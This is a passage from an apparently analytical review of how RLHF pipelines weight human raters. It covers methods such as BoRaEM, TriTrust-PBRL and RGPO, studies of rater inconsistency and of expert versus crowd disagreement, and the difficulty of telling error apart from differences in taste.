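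Shapley and Grofman trace the idea to John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which entrants try to pick the winner by predicting how other people will judge beauty. Raters who were asked which answer they themselves prefer were not predicting other people's judgments.

This definition of correctness can also keep a developer's tests from revealing the problem. Across all items, the weighted panel matches the consensus 98.7% of the time and the equally weighted panel 93.0%, so a benchmark that uses the majority label as its answer key would show a gain of nearly six percentage points. All of that gain comes from contested items on which the smaller camp would otherwise have won.

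### What BoRaEM can and can't identify

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate scores and reliability together from pairwise comparisons. In their method, BoRaEM, $\beta$ runs from 1 for an ideal rater through 0 for someone who clicks at random to -1 for an adversary. The algorithm repeatedly updates the scores using the current values of $\beta$, and then updates $\beta$ using the current scores:

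$$\beta_s = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the score of the option the rater chose on item $i$ minus the score of the one she rejected, and $\kappa_i$ is a positive number that the algorithm recalculates in each round. A rater who keeps choosing options with lower scores has a negative sum and so a negative $\beta$. If every $d_i$ is either 1 or $-1$ and she picks the higher-scoring option with frequency $p$, repeated updates settle at $\beta = \log(p/(1-p))$, ignoring the limits on $\beta$ and some stabilizing terms. This is the log-odds weight again, except that $p$ measures her agreement with the shared scores instead of her competence.

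The probability of a label depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the score gap, so doubling all the scores and halving every $\beta$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Shejole and colleagues therefore fix the average score at zero and the typical size of the scores at one. This makes $\beta$ comparable between raters, as long as all raters share the same scores.

It no longer works if raters may have different scores. Each rater's labels then depend on the product of her own $\beta$ and her own score gap, and no rule about the scale of shared scores can separate the two. Suppose a developer shows several raters a warm and a brisk answer many times. These two accounts of their choices fit equally well:

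| How often she picks the warm answer | If the warm answer is better for everyone, by a gap of 1 | If everyone has a $\beta$ of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Highly competent, $\beta$ = 2.20 | Likes warmth a lot, gap of 2.20 |
| 60% | Slightly competent, $\beta$ = 0.41 | Likes warmth a little, gap of 0.41 |
| 50% | Clicks at random, $\beta$ = 0 | Doesn't care |
| 10% | Adversary, $\beta$ = -2.20 | Likes briskness a lot, gap of -2.20 |

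More labels on this pair, however many, could not show which column is right, although the two call for opposite treatment. If the rater in the last row chooses the brisk answer, her label is evidence for the warm one under the first account, but shows what she wants under the second. The developer could set every rater's personal scores to the same typical size, but this assumes that all raters care equally and attributes every difference in consistency to competence.

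Labels on many different pairs are more informative. Changing a positive $\beta$ changes how consistent the model predicts a rater's choices will be, but not which option it predicts she will prefer. If she reliably prefers some lower-scoring answers, no value of $\beta$ will fit her labels well.

Raj (2026) illustrates this limit in *PEBS* with PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in 75 countries. Raj gave each rater a personal slope and offset on one shared reward, and pulled uncertain estimates towards the average. This reduced the error in predicting raters' scores by 8.6%, but the share of pairs for which the model predicted the right preference stayed at 68.3%. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope. So hardly anyone in PRISM seems to have preferences that are generally the opposite of the others', though the slopes can't show how many people differ on particular kinds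 of answer.

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two real datasets, both with an answer key. In one, 4,091 workers compared photographs of faces and said which person was older. BoRaEM ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for the standard model without $\beta$. In the other, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read, and BoRaEM scored 69.6% to the standard model's 68.0%. They call reading difficulty subjective, but they scored the results against standardized reading levels. They generated their artificial data from one set of scores shared by all workers. None of these tests could show what the method does to a group with different tastes.

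### Reversing the raters who disagree

TriTrust-PBRL, a method for training simulated robots, reverses the labels of raters who consistently oppose the rest. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as BoRaEM but replaces the fixed list of scores with a neural network that scores a robot's behaviour. Each rater has a trust value, which plays the role of $\beta$. During training, it rises if her labels agree with the network's current scores, moves towards zero if they are unrelated, and becomes negative if they oppose them.

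If every score and every trust value changed sign, the probabilities of the labels would stay the same, but the robot would learn to do the opposite. We therefore can't tell from the labels which raters are reliable and which are adversaries. Hosseini and colleagues settle this by starting with equal trust in every rater and a reward of zero, so the first training step is roughly a majority vote. The larger side determines the direction of the reward, and later steps reinforce it.

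In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, the method found the right direction every time, but with one reliable rater and three adversaries it never did. With ten raters, it succeeded about 99% of the time whenever reliable raters outnumbered adversaries, and did about as well as chance when the two groups were equal. Raters who answered at random made little difference, so the method needs reliable raters to be a majority only of those with a consistent opinion.

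Where that condition held, the gains were large. In one task, with one adversary among four raters, a robot trained with TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time. A standard method that weighted all raters equally had a success rate close to zero, and one that filtered out suspicious labels reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate. In another task, with two reliable raters, two random ones and 500 comparisons, the robot scored 533 when the fifth rater was an adversary and 263 when the fifth was also random. A consistent adversary is more useful than a random rater because the method can reverse the adversary's labels.

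All these raters were simulated, and they all judged by one true reward or its exact opposite. Suppose instead that Ana, Ben and Chloe always prefer the brisker answer and Eva always prefers the warmer one. Eva's labels would look just like those of the simulated adversary. In the runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, the average trust value was about 0.84 for the reliable raters and -0.84 for the adversary. With values like these, Eva's vote for warmth would count as a fourth vote for briskness, so taking part would work against her own preference.

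A rater who disagrees only some of the time loses less trust. When Hosseini and colleagues had the adversary oppose the true reward at random on a quarter or half of the comparisons, the trust assigned to her ended near zero or slightly positive. This resembles the two-camp example, where the smaller camp keeps some weight if it differs on one item in five but loses all of it if it differs on half.

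### A true preference in open-ended tasks

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the Dawid-Skene procedure to training language models. Their method, RGPO, assumes that each comparison has a hidden "true preference", which may be a tie. It estimates this preference together with each annotator's error rates, and removes comparisons it classifies as ties. It then gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. If the annotators are equally reliable, a unanimous vote has an agreement score of 1, and a three-to-two vote has a score of 0.03.

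Huang and colleagues write that the true preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer", and describe it as a way to combine conflicting annotations. Yet they treat an annotator's rate of agreement with it as her accuracy, and attribute low agreement to a lack of expertise, noise or adversarial labelling. They acknowledge that human feedback mostly concerns open-ended tasks, which rarely have one correct response, and that some disagreement comes from conflicting personal preferences. Their mathematics does not represent such preferences separately, so they lower an annotator's reliability just as mistakes do.

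Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on helpfulness judgments from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons and 227 annotators, whose average estimated reliability was 65%. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so they used each annotation's position in the list as a substitute. If different people filled the same position, its reliability score does not describe any one of them.

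RGPO improved most of the results and made a few slightly worse. For a Llama 3 model trained on MultiPref with one common method, RGPO raised the win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%. In the best case, with a Qwen2.5 model and another method, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, rose from 73.1% to 80.1%. These benchmarks measure how often a model's answers beat a competitor's. They don't measure whether annotators whose labels lost weight would like the new model's answers less.

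Part of the improvement doesn't depend on a hidden true preference. MultiPref's annotators stated how confident they were. When Huang and colleagues discarded only the labels that annotators themselves had marked as unsure or as random guesses, the Arena-Hard result rose to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as RGPO's.

RGPO may also suppress differences of taste less than its assumption suggests. On MultiPref, a simple vote produced ties in 12.3% of comparisons and RGPO in 29.0%, which removed about 1,750 more comparisons from training. Huang and colleagues find that factual and mathematical questions tend to receive high weights, and creative writing and subjective advice low ones. Where opinion is evenly divided, the model therefore learns less from either side, which seems better than learning the majority's taste with full confidence. The risk is greater for a small group that often disagrees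 with the rest. RGPO rates its members as less reliable and treats their opponents as reliable annotators who agree with each other, so comparisons that divide the two groups keep a high weight.

### Spam and sabotage

The best defence of all three methods is that many bad labels express no taste. People paid by the task have a reason to click quickly, and some always choose the left option or misread the scale. Someone who clicks at random has expressed no preference for equal weights to protect. In MultiPref, annotators marked 293 of their 41,844 labels as random guesses, and people trying to hide their guessing would not have marked theirs.

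Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the face data until they made up 44% of the workers. Some clicked at random, some favoured one side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. Methods that estimated each worker's reliability maintained their ranking quality, while that of the standard model fell substantially. Estimating reliability produced a much larger gain here than the 0.2 percentage points on the original data, from which the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy questions.

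If 44% of a pool click at random and the rest are right 90% of the time, a panel of three members drawn at random, with equal votes, is right 81% of the time. If the developer can identify the random clickers and ignore them, the figure rises to 88%. Random clicking also harms people with minority tastes, because it dilutes their honest labels as much as anyone else's.

This defence justifies removing people who answer carelessly or in bad faith, but it doesn't justify using agreement with the majority to find them if another test can find them without penalizing honest dissenters.

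### Evidence that could separate the cases

A developer can narrow down why a rater disagrees with the consensus by asking her the same question again, testing her on questions that nearly everyone answers alike, and seeing whether she gives the same labels as others who disagree. The table shows how often each kind of rater would pass these checks.

| Why the rater disagrees | Repeats her own label | Right on questions with an agreed answer | Matches another rater of the same kind |
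|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Slips on one item in five | 68% | 80% | 68% |
| Reads the scale backwards | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Shares a mistake with others, on one item in five | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shares a taste with others, on one item in five | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testing raters on questions with agreed answers is the easiest way to catch spam. The creators of the face dataset used this test to check workers on pairs with a large age difference. With 20 such questions and a pass mark of 16, only about 0.6% of random clickers would pass. The smaller camp would pass easily, because the test includes none of the items on which it differs. But easy questions can't show that Eva knows more about doses than Ana, so they justify excluding spammers but not weighting raters by log-odds.

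Asking raters the same question twice detects carelessness even when there is no agreed answer. Swapping the two options the second time also exposes raters who always choose the same side. But an inconsistent rater is not necessarily careless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels come from people with no real preference, and that others reflect weak preferences that depend on context. Both a saboteur who always chooses the worse answer and someone with unusual tastes would pass the repeated-question check.

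The last column assumes that raters err independently, which is false in the two-camp example. Two raters who each err at random on one item in five would agree on every one of 20 items only about once in 2,200 cases, while two members of the same camp would always agree. If dissenters agree with each other this closely, a single competence score for each rater is the wrong model.

A model with several reward functions can use this pattern. Hosseini and colleagues describe one, PrefMoE, which learns several rewards and weights them differently for each piece of behaviour. Liu and colleagues describe personalized models in which a rater's characteristics affect her scores. In the two-camp example, a single reward that follows the larger camp would predict 80% of the smaller camp's new labels, and a model with one reward for each camp would predict all of them. This comparison needs labels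 kept out of training, since a model with enough reward functions can fit any set of slips. It also needs many labels from each rater.

Another option is to collect a different kind of label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses the related problem of estimating both the average value of a response and how much opinions of it vary. Comparisons alone can't determine both quantities, but the paper proves that both become identifiable if raters also say whether each response exceeds two different quality thresholds. For the fever answers, the developer might ask whether the tone is acceptable and whether it is excellent. The replies would show how far opinions of the tone differ, but not whether anyone's opinion is mistaken.

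*Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains an AI judge to predict the whole distribution of human judgments instead of choosing a winner. Where the two camps disagree, the judge should predict a 60-40 split. The developer still has to decide what to do about the 40%. Liu and colleagues regard this as the central statistical challenge in handling differences between raters: whether to estimate an average, a separate result for each group, one for each rater, or a compromise that holds up under disagreement.

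None of the checks separates the last two rows of the table. If 40% of raters learned the dose from the same out-of-date leaflet, they would repeat their answers, pass the easy questions and agree with each other, just as people with a shared liking for warmth would. More raters or more labels of the same kind would not help. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the labels. A current medical reference can show that the leaflet is wrong, but there is no equivalent reference for tone.

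## What rater data show about the sources of disagreement

Whether log-odds weights suit a real dataset depends on why its raters disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the research, attributes disagreement to the item (such as an ambiguous text), the task (such as unclear instructions) and the rater's errors and preferences. A rater may also have no settled opinion but have to choose a label anyway, and that label is neither an estimate of a fact nor an expression of preference.

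### Raters who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such labels in two datasets. In PRISM, people score AI responses by how much they like them. In PluriHarms, 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The search for near-duplicates had four steps:

1. Use a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
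2. Measure how similar two prompts are by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 for identical prompts.
3. Keep pairs that the same person rated and whose similarity is at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice.
4. Call a pair inconsistent if the two scores differ by at least 15 points.

By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. A few careless raters can't explain this, because the median PluriHarms rater was inconsistent on 36.7% of her own pairs.

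Both rates include some reasonable differences. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompts or the responses were not identical, so the rater may have had a good reason to change her score. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. The rate is 54.9% in a robustness check that uses the same threshold but a much larger pool of pairs.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered the prompts equivalent in three pairs and one prompt more harmful in the other four, for instance because it asked for more graphic detail. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt the researchers also considered worse. The equivalent pairs are better evidence of inconsistency. In those pairs, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points, and one person gave scores of 100 and 0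 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

PRISM also contains 44 cases in which someone gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by hand:

- In 25 cases they saw no plausible basis for a preference. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- In 14, the rater seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. Someone gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can seem either balanced or evasive.
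- In four, the rater had probably not read the response properly.
- In one, the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

These cases are good evidence that some labels express no settled taste, but weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that such labels are common in judgments about values. All 25 cases without a plausible preference involved greetings, thanks or factual questions, and only four of the 44 cases concerned ethics or politics. The analysis excluded repeats with similar scores, so 25 out of 44 is not an estimate of the share of all labels that express no settled taste.

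*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a cleaner test, a planned repeat in which ten people compared the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few cases that difference could be chance. We would expect a rate of 68% from people who always have a settled preference but mistakenly choose the other response one time in five.

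People seem more consistent with themselves when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two responses were, and when they repeated a rating, the score never changed by more than one point. Different raters still agreed only moderately about similarity of meaning, with a rank correlation of 0.445.

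### Are consistent raters better raters?

For their best-known results, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of consistency. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of her ratings}}.$$

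A ratio of 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts. Raters below the median ratio, the more consistent half, gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive as well as noisier, so their errors do not simply cancel out.

But this ratio compares answers to different questions, and PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe prompts. Suppose five prompts about children range from a question about storing medicine safely to a request for help in hurting a child. A rater who scores them 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 may be judging each one carefully but will have a high ratio. A rater who scores all five at 90 has a ratio of zero, so she counts as both perfectly consistent and harsher. Part of the 13-point gap may therefore come from the measure itself, and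 the gap does not show that consistent raters are right about harm.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two (28 of 150), but removing the inconsistent half changes only the 17, or 11.3%. Some of these were probably close calls that could also change if a developer removed a random half of the raters.

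In a model of 97 raters, race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological traits all had small effects on inconsistency, none of them statistically significant at the 5% level. Of the remaining variance, the theme accounted for about 51% and the individual rater for only 11%. A developer therefore can't screen out inconsistent people by their background, and a single reliability weight for each person would miss most of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a trained reward model.

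### Why raters choose different answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for causes of disagreement in the prompts and responses. Raters' preferences diverged in 39% of comparisons in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 such disagreements in each dataset, and three of the researchers then classified 50 new disagreements from each.

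Response length contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Format contributed to 20% and 32%, prompts with more than one valid reading to 20% and 22%, and errors in a response to 14% and 24%. The percentages overlap because a disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as style or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes.

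That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the raters. Responses often differ in length even when raters agree on which is better, so we would need to know how often this happens to tell whether length causes disagreement. The 75% also includes ambiguous prompts, where raters with the same taste may disagree because one thinks the user wants a short story and another thinks he wants a recipe.

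In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to separate disagreement caused by misread tasks, unclear instructions and differing values. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of an AI system's replies in 350 conversations. For each rater, they derived simple rules that use features of a conversation, such as a false claim or a change of subject, to predict whether she calls it unsafe. They then compared these with rules derived from safety experts' labels.

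Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the AI system's reply. Others objected when the system changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the instructions did not clearly address. College-educated raters considered it unsafe to suggest tea for a cough, perhaps because this resembled medical advice, while those with a high school education or less considered it safe.

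Weighting raters by their agreement with the experts would count all of these raters as less competent. Better training would help the first group, clearer instructions would help the second, and resolving the difference over tea requires deciding whose standard to use. But the rules can't settle how to classify each case. The raters may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, or about the factual question of whether the advice is risky at all. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear instructions and differing values are often hard to tell apart.

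### Differences between groups

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) interpret disagreement in their harm ratings, which Ghafouri and colleagues later used, as a sign of differing values. Raters who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. But traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model allowed them to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Some of the variance arises because everyone considers certain prompts more harmful than others, so traits explain a somewhat larger share of the disagreement than of the total variance.

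People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 60 may mean the same as another's 75. The per-rater adjustment that Raj tested on PRISM also reduced the error in predicting PluriHarms ratings by 9.7%. Of six traits in PRISM, only gender was clearly linked to these adjustments, and it explained just 1.8% of the variation in raters' baseline scores.

A low average rate of disagreement can hide large differences on the few items that matter most to a group. Suppose a group makes up 10% of raters and disagrees with everyone else on the 5% of items that concern it. Its dissenting labels are 0.5% of the dataset, but a majority vote goes against the group on all of those items. To address this problem for offensive text, Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein built a model in 2023 that predicts which group a text targets and how members of that group would rate it.

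In DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the majority called safe. They suggest adding each group's distinctive rules to the majority's, so that an objection from any group is enough to flag a conversation. Adding groups could make the standard stricter but never looser, so this approach would protect groups that find a reply harmful, but not groups that find it useful and would lose it.

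### Experts and ordinary raters

MultiPref allows a direct test of expert weighting because two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field label each comparison (*ResponseRank*, 2025). In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In the remaining differences, one pair called the responses equal.

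When both experts oppose both crowdworkers, equal votes produce a tie, and any extra weight for the experts decides it in their favour. That happens in about 265 comparisons, or 2.5% of the dataset. Extra weight also changes the result in some cases where a single rater marks a tie. But the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of comparisons, and when they choose opposite responses, their equal weights cancel and the crowdworkers decide.

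The effect also depends on what the developer does with the labels. Replacing crowd labels with expert labels left the ranking of six AI models unchanged, because many of the differences cancelled out. But Jha estimates an 86% probability that a ranking of ten models would change. Reward-model training uses the individual labels, so the differences don't cancel out in the same way.

Jha's figures pool all kinds of prompts, but studies of particular subjects suggest that the effect varies by subject. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 graduates of writing programmes and 516 other college-educated readers to compare short passages by human writers and AI models. When the models had only received instructions, the reported odds imply that the writing graduates preferred the AI passage for its quality about 27% of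 the time and the general readers about 57%, so following the writing graduates would reverse the general readers' result. After the researchers trained a model on each author's books, the figures were 58% and 70%, so both groups favoured AI.

The trained readers agreed with each other much more than the general readers did. The trained readers may notice clichés that others miss, or they may have learned the same taste in similar programmes, and their agreement fits both explanations.

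The case for expert weights is clearer in medicine. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians found clear differences between AI systems in accuracy and potential harm, while ten laypeople rated all the systems favourably. But the groups partly judged different qualities. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. A patient needs an answer to be both correct and understandable, and physicians are not obviously better judges of whether it is understandable.

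*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that crowdworkers gave higher scores than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathic communication. The paper suggests that crowdworkers lack training and respond to a writer's apparent intentions instead of the words. But if the aim is to comfort someone without such training, the crowdworkers' reaction may be more relevant.

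Experts can also disagree with each other on the questions where mistakes would be most dangerous. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health. Their reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities they rated, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reliability was lowest for suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another emphasized keeping the person engaged, and the third considered cultural background.

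Jafari and colleagues interpret the psychiatrists' disagreement as a conflict of professional values rather than error. Some of it may still be about facts, because whether directive or engaging replies prevent more suicides is an empirical question, and a psychiatrist with a coherent philosophy can be wrong about it. Until someone measures the outcomes, a developer who gives one psychiatrist more weight is choosing a philosophy without evidence that it works better.

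Experts as well as non-experts disagree more on some texts than on others. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where language models agreed on the label, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. Agreement among non-experts fell by a similar amount. Hiring better raters would probably not remove disagreement that comes from the text itself.

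### How much each design can attribute

*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) gives the most complete breakdown of the variance in ratings, though only for a narrow task. Three people rated the emojis that language models had produced for a set of sentences. Because everyone rated everything, the analysis could separate raters' general leniency (29.1% of the variance) from their individual reactions to particular sentences (22.9%). Differences between sentences that affected all raters alike accounted for 7.3%, and 32.6% was unexplained. The individual reactions are the closest of these to taste, but they could also include lasting misreadings. The percentages are rough because there were only three raters.

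| Design | What it attributes | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| The same person repeats a comparison (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 32% of preferences do not recur | Slips, changes of mind and having no opinion |
| The same person rates similar prompts (Ghafouri and colleagues) | 20% to 36% of pairs are inconsistent | Instability and real differences between items |
| Researchers look for causes in the texts (Zhang and colleagues) | Style or ambiguity influences over 75% of disagreements, and errors 14% to 24% | Taste and different readings of the prompt |
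| Traits predict ratings (Li and colleagues) | 2% to 7% of the variance | All differences between people with similar traits |
| Two experts face two crowdworkers (Jha) | Opposite winners in 9.2% of cases where each pair agrees | Knowledge and professional taste |

The same label can reflect both the unstable answers that Ghafouri and colleagues emphasize and the individual preferences that Zhang and colleagues emphasize. A rater may find a long answer thorough on Monday and wordy on Thursday. Zhang and colleagues would attribute her disagreement with other raters to the answer's length, while Ghafouri and colleagues would say that she constructed her preference on the spot. The two studies also select different cases, since Zhang and colleagues leave out disagreements in which every preference was slight, and slight preferences may be the least stable.

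The weak effect of traits is evidence against the idea that demographic groups have sharply different values about AI harm in general. It does not show that most disagreement is noise, because two people of the same age, education and politics can still want different things.

Even with better data, no single percentage would divide disagreement between error and taste. Suppose two raters each slip on one label in five, so that each repeats her own choice 68% of the time, and they disagree with each other on 40% of comparisons. If their settled preferences differ on a share $d$ of comparisons, then

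$$0.68\,d + 0.32\,(1-d) = 0.40,$$

which gives $d \approx 22\%$. If neither rater ever slipped, they would disagree on 22% of comparisons. If they slipped as before but had the same tastes, they would disagree on 32%. Removing the difference in taste therefore eliminates only a fifth of their disagreement, yet more than half of it would remain if the slips disappeared.

To make this calculation with real labels, a developer needs several people to judge the same comparisons, each judging some of them twice. MultiPref has four people's labels for each comparison, but only one from each person. PRISM has repeats, but as Jha points out, no two of its participants rated the same item. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged answers to their own questions, so their repeats can't show how often two people with settled preferences would disagree.
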